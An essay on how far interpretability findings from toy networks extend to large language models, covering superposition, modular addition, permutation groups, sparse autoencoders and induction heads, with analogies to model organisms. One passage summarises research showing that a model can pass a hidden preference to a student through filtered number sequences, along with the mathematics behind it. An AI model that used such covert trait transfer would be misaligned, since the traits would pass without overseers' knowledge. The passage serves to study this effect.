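Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and found a pattern they hadn't built in. As they made the features gradually rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell, but it stayed near one half over a wide range because the features had formed opposite pairs. Individual features' shares of a dimension clustered around a few fractions. Each fraction matches a shape, and equals the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by its number of corners: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which looks like a cube with its top face twisted.

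When five features shared three dimensions, three of them formed a triangle and the other two an opposite pair at right angles to it, so the two groups didn't interfere with each other. The features' shares therefore didn't cluster at 3/5 of a dimension, the value an even split would give. Elhage and colleagues trace these shapes to the loss. If only one feature is active at a time, reducing interference is much like the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to the surface of a sphere would arrange themselves. The geometry therefore follows largely from the problem the researchers set, although they only noticed it after training the networks.

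The sudden changes during learning have more to do with gradient descent. In one network with many equally important features, all of them ended up in opposite pairs. During training, a feature's share of a dimension would stay level and then jump, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. McGrath suggests that the network may be moving between separate minima. In another experiment, six features in two groups of three shared three dimensions. Training went through distinct stages, each of which rearranged the arrows in a simple way, and the route differed between runs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the apparently smooth progress of larger networks consists of many small jumps, but they are unsure whether their findings about learning extend to real networks.

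Training can also defeat the maker's purpose. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer so that they could study individual neurons, but training produced networks that bypassed it. If the layer had biases, for example, they became large enough to keep the neurons' inputs positive, and ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged. The team regarded this as a serious weakness in the design. They then trained networks to output the absolute value of every input, which couldn't be done without the hidden ReLU.

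The absolute-value task was stipulated in advance, but some of the networks trained on it learned a mechanism nobody had designed, which let them fit the computation into too few neurons. One neuron stores two features with weights of 2 and −1/2 and reads them out with weights of 1/2 and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so the first output is correctly 1, but the second has an error of 4. When the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, so the second output is correctly 1, and the first has an error of only 1/4. A second neuron corrects the large error by pushing the second output below zero, so that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

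### Stipulated data and grown weights

It therefore makes more sense to classify the parts of a toy network separately than to classify the whole. The researcher chooses the data, the layout and the loss, and training produces the weights. Liu points out in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) that physicists get their data from nature, but AI researchers can design both their data and their networks, so "toy" may describe either. By this definition, a full-sized language model trained on artificial puzzles is a toy model, though it is not a toy network. The superposition network and the addition network are both simple networks trained on simple data.

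A researcher can find out which part a result depends on by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Elhage and colleagues did this by changing which features occurred together. With four features in two dimensions, features always active together got perpendicular arrows, and features never active together got opposite ones. They then put three pairs of features into two dimensions, with the two features in each pair always active together. When the pairs were active less than about 5% of the time, the arrows formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the pairs became more common, partners began to merge into a single direction, and all three pairs had merged once their frequency reached somewhere between a quarter and a half.

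So the geometry depends heavily on the data. To predict how features are arranged in a language model, someone would need to know which ones occur together and how often, and nobody has specified that. The finding that gradient descent can get stuck depends less on the data, because it doesn't require the features to be independent or to have values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The addition network combines construction and training differently. The researchers specified the task completely, but the circles in the weights came from training. The inputs are just the numbers to be added, so there is no stipulated feature to compare with a real one. Whether a language model also uses circles therefore depends on what training does with a very different mixture of data.

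A claim that depends on both the constructed and the trained parts of a toy network needs separate evidence for each. One example is the claim that language models use superposition because their features are rare. The rarity was stipulated in the toy network, so someone has to show that features in language models are rare too. The toy network learned its response to rarity in training, so there also has to be a reason to think that training produces the same response in a large network.

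Liu recommends moving from the toy to the real system one change at a time, which can help trace a failure to a particular change. In one example, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, behaved unexpectedly. A student saw the same behaviour in a small network trained on two-dimensional data, but a measurement that worked on the small network didn't work on the image generator, and it was unclear whether the behaviour had the same cause in both. Liu suggested keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one from each class. If the small network's explanation held there, network size would not be the reason the explanation had failed, and the student could then make the data more complex.

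### Organisms and networks as carriers

Some philosophers of biology would say that the choice between specimen and model is badly posed. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms*, argue that model organisms carry models without being models themselves. They adapt an account of scientific representation by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, who often use the example of the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a hydraulic computer from the 1950s in which water flows through pipes and tanks. An economist interprets the water as money and the tanks as sectors of the economy, but she doesn't interpret the pump as anything. For Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, the model consists of the parts she interprets together with her interpretation, and the machine as a whole is only its carrier.

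Their biological example is the ABC model of flower development, which researchers built from genetic work on *Arabidopsis* and snapdragons. It has three kinds of gene activity, called A, B and C. A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels. The model covers only these genes and where they are active in the young flower. It leaves out the rest of the plant, which keeps the flower alive.

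A trained toy network fits this description well. Rotating all the arrows in the superposition network together does not change its outputs, so Elhage and colleagues align their solutions by rotation before comparing them. The angles between a pentagon's arrows are part of the model, while the direction the pentagon points is a property of the carrier. On the carrier view, stipulation comes in when we interpret the third input, which is really a random number, as a detector for floppy ears, just as we might interpret water as money. The weights need no such interpretation, because they are the weights of a neural network.

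The second advantage of the view concerns scope. Ankeny and Leonelli attribute representational scope to an organism, but Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, attribute it to each model that the organism carries. In their hypothetical example, one organism carries three models, which apply to mice and their close relatives, to mammals, and to all animals. The superposition network could likewise carry a model of how rare features share dimensions, which might apply to most neural networks with rare features; a model of pentagons, which might apply to hardly any networks; and a model of jumps during training, which might apply to networks whose loss has separate minima. There would then be no general answer to how far results from a toy network extend.

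Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda hope that their view will ease the dispute between philosophers who think organisms are models and those who, like Levy and Currie, think they are specimens. Their view does remove one confusion, since it allows a toy network to be a real neural network and still carry a model of something else. But Levy and Currie were asking what justifies inferences from model organisms, which Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda acknowledge they haven't discussed. A mouse and the Phillips-Newlyn machine are both carriers, but they support inferences differently. The economist needs evidence that money moves through an economy as water moves through the machine, whereas a biologist who works on mice can also rely on shared ancestry.

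Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda accept this difference. They say that research on organisms relies on a similarity between what happens in the carrier and in the target, usually due to common ancestry, and they agree with Levy and Currie that relatedness matters when biologists choose an organism. An interpretability researcher is in the economist's position for the stipulated inputs and needs evidence about the features of large networks, but for the weights she needs a substitute for shared ancestry.

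## What could do the work of common ancestry for neural networks

Squid and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a retina, but their last common ancestor had at most a patch of light-sensitive cells. The two lineages evolved the lens separately. Biologists call such a trait homoplastic, and one that two species inherited from a common ancestor homologous. Levy and Currie consider it standard for inferences from model organisms to rely on homology. An inherited trait can last for hundreds of millions of years because parents pass such faithful copies of their genes to their offspring.

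Inheritance preserves arbitrary details along with useful ones, while separate evolution tends to reproduce only what the problem and the available materials require. In vertebrates, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In squid the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot. A biologist who had dissected only mice could correctly predict that humans have a blind spot, while one who had dissected only squid would be right about the lens but wrong about the blind spot. Optics favours a lens in any eye that forms sharp images, but it doesn't determine which way round the retina goes.

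Convergence can still support an inference. After Rosa and Seibel estimated the colossal squid's food needs from its relatives, they compared the result with the needs of other animals that hunt at high speed. Fast hunters need a lot of food whatever their ancestors were. As Levy and Currie point out, the second comparison relies on a shared way of life and not on kinship.

Two networks trained separately from random weights inherit nothing from each other, so any likeness between them is homoplastic. It must come from causes that acted on both, such as the architecture, the training rule or the data, or from the task having few good solutions. If the comparison with eyes is right, a toy network should be a better guide to what a task requires than to details that could easily have been different. Researchers can check this most easily on small tasks, where they can train many networks and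 try to work out what each one does.

### Rearranging five objects

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row, and doing any two in succession has the same result as doing a single one of the 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict that single rearrangement from the two. They did the same for six other sets of operations, including addition modulo 113. Mathematicians call such sets groups.

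Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks solve all seven tasks by one method. The network represents each operation as a matrix, which is a square table of numbers. It then multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Every group has a fixed list of basic ways, called irreducible representations, to turn its operations into matrices. For modular addition, these are essentially the circles described earlier, one for each frequency. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest useful one depends only on whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Two others use four-by-four matrices.

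The paper distinguishes strong universality, in which all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but implement them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues found support only for the weak form. They trained two architectures with four random seeds for each group, and all the networks appeared to use the matrix method, but different seeds led to different representations. Across fifty seeds on the five-object task, networks most often learned two representations, usually the odd-or-even one and one of the four-row ones. Other runs learned more representations or different ones, and no run learned the largest. Transformers also learned fewer representations than simpler networks without attention, although they had more weights.

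Strong universality fails for addition modulo 113 because the task does not favour any frequency. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 only relabels the numbers. Every correct sum remains correct, but the frequencies change, and the right multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. Doubling, for example, turns the circle with frequency 1 into the circle with frequency 2. The frequencies a network learns therefore depend on its random starting weights and the random sample of training examples. There are 56 distinct frequencies, which gives about 3.8 million possible sets of five. If training picked five at random for each of two networks, they would have on average 0.45 frequencies in common. They would add by the same method, but a researcher who knew the frequencies of one would know almost nothing about those of the other.

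The representations for rearrangements are not interchangeable in this way, so training can favour some of them. Chughtai and colleagues expected training to favour those with smaller matrices. They found a loose trend in that direction, but one of the two four-row representations appeared much more often than the other, and they could not explain why.

### Rival accounts of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this setup and trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. They found neurons that track where particular objects go, but apart from the odd-or-even representation, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices.

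Suppose that a neuron tracks whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves this object to some place $k$. The second moves whatever is in some place $j$ to place 5, so the object ends up there exactly when $k = j$. In an idealised version of the neuron, the five places have the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The neuron's input is the value for $k$ minus the value for $j$, which is zero only when the two places match. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify any rearrangement. The set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5 is an example of a coset, which gives the account its name.

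Stander and colleagues tested the account by interfering with the networks. Reversing the sign of both parts of a neuron's input should not reduce accuracy, because parts that cancel will still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing the sign of only one part should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the more common four-row representation, the network uses five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. Rearranging the objects corresponds to rearranging the arrows, so the network's weights fit both the matrices of the first account and the cosets of the second. The circuit needs at least 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of arrows. The less common four-row representation needs at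 least ten arrows and therefore at least 100 neurons. How often training produces a representation follows the number of arrows it needs, not the size of its matrices, which solves the puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues left open.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. An account that leaves out something important will give a poor guarantee. On 100 networks trained to rearrange five objects, the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy every time, while the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. Some of the others had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had got stuck in a worse solution. They also tried the sign reversals and similar interventions on a network that the coset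 account can't describe, and the results were in the same direction as before, so passing those tests was weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

This history should make us cautious about reports that all networks of some type work alike. The two earlier papers each reported a single method across all their networks, but the methods were different. The researchers had every weight, every possible input and a complete mathematical theory of the task, none of which anyone has for everything a language model does.

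### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition has had a similar dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that many did not use the clock, the trigonometric method of Nanda and colleagues. Some averaged the two input points instead. If the inputs sit at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between them is

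$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

The second bracket depends only on the sum of the angles, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network can find the sum from the line, much as one might identify a slice of pizza, and Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza.

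The method's weakness is that the first factor depends on the difference between the inputs. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle even though their sums differ. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from such a network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

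Which method appeared depended on a setting that varied the role of attention. At the lowest setting, the network gave every position equal attention, and at the highest it learned where to attend. Low settings mostly produced pizzas and high settings mostly produced clocks. The switch between them was fairly sharp and came at a higher setting in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, and many used neither, arranging the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve instead. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two, three and four layers. Language models have many more layers, so this trend is a reason to doubt that results from one-layer networks will extend to them.

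Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers have since argued that the variety is mostly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes clocks and pizzas as versions of one strategy, based on a theorem about remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although neither remainder alone identifies it. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

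Any two networks that add correctly are alike under a vague enough description, so a claim like this needs to predict something more. It predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs for the right answer to clearly outscore the wrong ones, and this number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the paper's formula gives at least an 87% chance that five randomly drawn frequencies will make the right answer outscore every wrong one by more than 0.5, where the highest possible score is 5. The particular frequencies hardly matter as long as there are enough of them, which fits what happens across seeds.

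Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and examined the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they did in a pizza network. If they are right, the middle of Nanda and colleagues' account of their addition network needs revising, though the part about the circles does not. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs. It depended heavily on that distance in the pizza network and much less in the clock network, and finding the same shape at one layer doesn't remove that difference.

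Even Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found an exception. In networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude only that universality might be true after all, because the clock and the pizza are no longer a counterexample.

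### Language models with different seeds

Nobody can work out a language model's whole algorithm, so researchers compare parts of it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues gave the same 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, to GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they looked for one in the other models that responded to the same tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts, and most of those that did had a clear interpretation.

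Comparing single neurons is a strict test of similarity. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, as superposition implies, two networks could represent the same features without having any neurons in common, so the figure may understate how alike the models are. But interpretability researchers prefer to study neurons they can interpret. If those are also the neurons most likely to recur, the published examples will make networks look more uniform than they are.

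Two networks can also be compared more loosely, by whether they treat the same things as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also from 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to check whether the captions that a language model places close together belong to pictures that a vision model places close together. More capable language models matched the vision models better. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging because the data all come from the same world. But the best match scored only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they left open whether that is strong or weak.

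In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić objected that common measures of similarity rate larger networks as more similar even when they aren't. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Networks still matched significantly in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are.

Even if Huh and colleagues are entirely right, this kind of convergence gives little reason to generalise from toy networks to large ones. In their account, networks become more alike as they become more capable and learn from broader data. That is a reason to generalise from one large language model to another, but a network trained only on sums modulo 113 has too little data about the world to converge on a representation of it.

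### Architecture, training rule, data and task

Of these shared causes, architecture could replace ancestry only in part. It clearly matters, since changing how a network combines its two inputs can change its representation from a disc to a torus. But the GPT-2 models had identical architectures and few neurons in common, and networks of one design learned different representations of the same rearrangements. An architecture, somewhat like a body plan, limits which mechanisms a network can have but doesn't determine which one it learns.

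A shared training rule gives more reason than a shared task to expect two networks to be alike inside. The rearrangement task alone doesn't explain why training tends to produce circuits with 25 neurons rather than 100, because both give correct answers. Smaller circuits may be easier for gradient descent to find, or weight decay may favour them. Other evidence comes from networks that didn't learn by gradient descent. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder evolved small networks that each draw one picture, by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the insides were very different. Changing one weight in an evolved network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as how far a skull's mouth was open, while in the trained network the same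 parts were fragmented and entangled with one another. If two networks both learned by gradient descent, this difference in training method at least can't be what makes them differ.

Shared data may be the strongest influence on which features networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues cite Chris Olah's team, who found curve detectors in the early layers of many image-recognition networks. Photographs of almost anything contain curves, so it isn't surprising that networks trained on them detect curves. Shared data gives little reason to expect toy networks to have the same features as larger networks, because toy networks are usually trained on synthetic data. In language models, the effect of the data is also hard to separate from the effect of the task, which is to predict the data.

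The task itself is the best candidate for a substitute for common ancestry in toy networks. When a problem has few efficient solutions, we should expect training to find similar ones repeatedly, just as separate lineages evolved lenses. In modular addition, for example, a network can get the right answer using a single frequency, but that answer then scores barely higher than the wrong ones, and training rarely produces such a solution. This convergence only helps if the large network has to solve the same problem. That problem may be a small part of a much larger one, and the large network may have so much spare capacity that it doesn't need an efficient solution. A language model could memorise the sums of all pairs of one-digit numbers using little of its capacity.

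None of these causes preserves arbitrary details, so separately trained networks have nothing that corresponds to the blind spot in vertebrate eyes. An interpretability researcher can therefore expect a mechanism to recur roughly to the extent that she can show why the alternatives are impossible, less efficient, or harder for gradient descent to reach. Biologists who rely on common ancestry can often expect related species to share a trait without knowing why it is there.

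### Networks with real parents

Some networks do have ancestors. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means they copy its trained weights and train the copy further on a smaller set of examples. In distillation, a student network instead learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. If the student starts from its own random weights, it acquires the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its mechanism.

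Nicolas Yax, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Stefano Palminteri borrowed a method from population genetics to reconstruct family trees of language models. Their method, PhyloLM, treats a prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as its variants. Two models count as close if they tend to continue the same prompts in the same way, just as two animal populations are close relatives if the same variants are common in both. Applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, PhyloLM largely recovered the known families, and the distances between models helped predict their benchmark scores.

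A tree built from similarities between models' answers doesn't prove descent. Two companies' models may give similar answers only because they were trained on much the same text, or on text written by the same chatbot. Biologists have the same trouble with homoplastic traits, which species share without inheriting them from a common ancestor. These traits can make distant species look closely related. Developers also sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. The merged model has two parents, so no simple tree is correct. A tree-building program will draw a tree from any table of distances, including one for toy networks with no common ancestor.

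In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can pass a preference to another model when the two have real common descent. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that broke the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The preference usually didn't transfer between models with different base models. The exception was a pair of OpenAI models that, according to the team, had started from the same initial weights.

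A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gives the teacher its new trait. For any input, let $J$ be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately $J\Delta$. If the student learns to imitate them by lowering the squared error, its first small step goes in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. How far this agrees with the teacher's own change is

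$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any input, including those unrelated to owls. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different table, so the expression is no longer a square and could be positive or negative.

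Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits but also had extra outputs that played no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only the extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. It then recognised more than half of the digits in a test, although it had never seen a digit in training. A student with different starting weights did not learn to recognise digits.

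These traits resemble the blind spot. A model doesn't need to love owls to produce number sequences, so there would be no reason to expect two models that learned the task independently to share that trait. Common descent makes such details predictable in fine-tuned models, so it is reasonable to start studying one model's quirks by looking at others fine-tuned from the same base.

### Which class a finding belongs to

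A toy network trained from scratch has no ancestors, so a researcher has to choose which class of networks to generalise to. The addition transformer belongs to many classes, including neural networks trained by gradient descent, transformers, one-layer transformers, and networks that do arithmetic. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. For example, an insurer gets different estimates of the life expectancy of a 60-year-old farmer who smokes depending on whether it treats him as a smoker, a farmer or a 60-year-old.

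| Class | Is the addition transformer a member? | Is a 2026 frontier model a member? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained by gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| Transformers | Yes | Usually |
| Networks trained on one synthetic task | Yes | No |
| Networks trained to predict natural text | No | Yes |
| Networks given long reinforcement learning | No | Yes |

The addition transformer and the frontier model share what is in the first two rows, but the other three could easily matter more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful outputs more likely. Its weights still change by small steps along a gradient, but the examples come from the model's own attempts and change as it improves, whereas the addition transformer was trained on a fixed list of sums. A finding about which features form on fixed data is therefore less likely to apply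 to the frontier model than a finding about gradient steps alone.

A finding about one network can be extended to the class of networks in which its causes are present. If weight decay causes the preference for small circuits, for example, the class is networks trained with a large enough penalty on their weights, on tasks that circuits of different sizes can solve. A language model might belong to that class for some of its abilities but not others. If small circuits are instead preferred because they are more likely to be already half-formed in the random starting weights, the class is different, and a very wide network might fall outside it because it has room for large circuits to be half-formed too. Training the rearrangement network at several widths, with and without weight decay, would help distinguish these explanations.

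## What happened when findings from small networks were checked in large ones

Training more small networks can help a researcher decide which class of networks a finding applies to, but she has to examine large networks to learn whether that class includes them. Researchers have checked three findings this way: superposition, addition on circles, and induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. Each held up in some respects and failed or stayed uncertain in others.

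A finding from a small network can include up to four types of claim: that a structure exists in the large network, that it works the same way there, that it explains some of the network's behaviour, or that a quantity has a particular value. One experiment can support one of these claims and undermine another, so whether a toy result generalised often has no single answer.

### Superposition

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 couldn't show that superposition occurs in language models, because the researchers had chosen the features themselves and made them rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) still called superposition a hypothesised cause of neurons that respond to unrelated things.

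The hypothesis did suggest a tool. If a layer has squeezed many rare features into a few neurons, a second network might be able to spread them out again. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It takes a layer's activations $x$, turns them into a much longer list $f$, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Gradient descent trains it to lower

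$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in $f$, so only a few are active at a time. Each column of $W_d$ is then a candidate direction for one feature. A sparse autoencoder performs the superposition network's two steps in the opposite order, first expanding a short list into a long sparse one and then compressing it.

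In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer. The network was a useful intermediate step because it was small but had learned from ordinary text, so nobody had specified its features. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the team broke a layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models, and extracted millions of features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers held that feature far above its normal strength, the model described itself as the bridge.

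The number of extracted features is poor evidence of how many the layer stores. The researcher chooses the length of the list $f$, and an autoencoder with 4,000 entries can return thousands of candidates whether the layer stores 300 features or 300,000. Interventions like the one on the bridge feature are better evidence, because they show that a direction affects what the model does.

Later studies raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers whose weights were still random. Automated tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, so an interpretable feature isn't necessarily something the network has learned. The same year, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. Simple classifiers that used the raw activations did better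 than classifiers that used autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar types of data, and the team made this research a lower priority. Superposition could still be common in language models even if sparse autoencoders recover it badly. But much of the evidence that concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge are in superposition came from autoencoder features, and these results weaken it.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested a numerical prediction. They modified the superposition network so that some features were much more common than others, with the $i$-th most common appearing at a rate proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They also used weight decay to control superposition directly. Strong weight decay made the network drop the rarer features. When they reversed the weight decay, so that training pushed every feature's arrow towards length 1,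 the network kept them all.

When the network dropped features, its loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so how quickly the loss fell in wider networks depended on the frequencies. When the network kept every feature, the loss came mostly from interference and fell in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden dimensions. This held for many frequency distributions, as long as they weren't too uneven.

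The geometry explains why. Take one arrow of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, and a second that points in a random direction. Their overlap is the second arrow's coordinate along the first. The squares of its $m$ coordinates sum to 1, and none of the coordinates is special, so each square is $1/m$ on average. The squared error from interference depends on the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves it. Careful arrangement can't do much better than this when there are many more arrows than dimensions. For $\nu$ arrows of length 1, the largest overlap is always at least

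$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

For 50,000 arrows in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.015, and $1/\sqrt{m}$ is about 0.016.

To compare the toy network with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and used the rows of the model's last table of weights, which has one row per token, as the arrows. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. From the lengths and overlaps of the rows, they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They also separated the models' loss into a part that shrinks with width and a part that doesn't. The shrinking part fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, while the exponent expected from the toy network was 1. Doubling the width would therefore remove about 47% of that part, compared with the predicted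 50%.

The exponent is the more informative of the two measurements. Random vectors would also have squared overlaps of $1/m$, so finding this in a language model is only weak evidence that training arranged the rows as it did in the toy network. The exponent could have been very different, because token frequencies in text have an $\alpha$ close to 1, and at that value a network that dropped its rarer features would improve only very slowly as it got wider.

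Superposition is not the only possible explanation for an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same job with some noise, and averaging over more of them also makes the loss fall in proportion to $1/m$. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Wider language models also tend to be deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Some of the agreement also came after the fact, because other researchers had published measurements of how loss falls with model size years before anyone built this toy network.

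Liu and colleagues used reversed weight decay to produce strong superposition in the toy network, but language models show it without reversed weight decay. The researchers suggest that language models' different loss function may be responsible, but they didn't test this. So superposition may have different causes in the two kinds of network.

The belief that language models keep their tokens in superposition now rests on measurements of language models, and researchers used the toy network only to work out what to measure. But the claim that interference determines how loss falls with width still depends partly on the toy network. The researchers tested how changing the strength of superposition affected loss, with the data and width fixed, in the toy network but not in the language models.

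### Induction heads

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions in the text. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with two attention layers and no layers of ordinary neurons. They found pairs of heads that work together to continue repeated patterns, and called the head in the later layer an induction head.

Suppose a text mentions Clara Voss, and "Clara" appears again a page later. A head in the first layer has marked each position with the token before it, so the position of "Voss" records that "Clara" preceded it. The induction head in the second layer attends to the position marked with the current token, "Clara", and raises the probability that the token there, "Voss", comes next. This works even if the name never appeared in training, because the head matches tokens within the current text. A network with one attention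 layer, such as the addition network, can't use this method.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, including in large models. In-context learning is a language model's ability to use material in its prompt to do better on what follows, without changing its weights. Large models also have layers of ordinary neurons, which make their weights much harder to analyse. So Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour, the copying of repeated sequences, and then tried to show that the heads they found in large models worked by the same mechanism as those in small ones.

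The evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning was strongest for small models. In attention-only networks with up to three layers, induction heads formed during training at about the time in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 survey, described the theory as a comprehensive explanation for transformers with only two attention layers, but added that it needed further ablation studies.

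*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports such studies on twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It compares induction heads with a more recently discovered type, the function vector head. For example, a prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then give "early". The correct answer, "late", isn't in the prompt, so copying an earlier token can't produce it. A function vector head produces a compact code for the task, in this case giving the opposite. Researchers can get a model to perform the task without informative examples by adding that code to its activations.

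Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both functions. To measure induction, they gave the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. To measure the function vector role, they recorded a head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

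The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, and function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads too, and researchers may attribute the damage to the wrong type of head.

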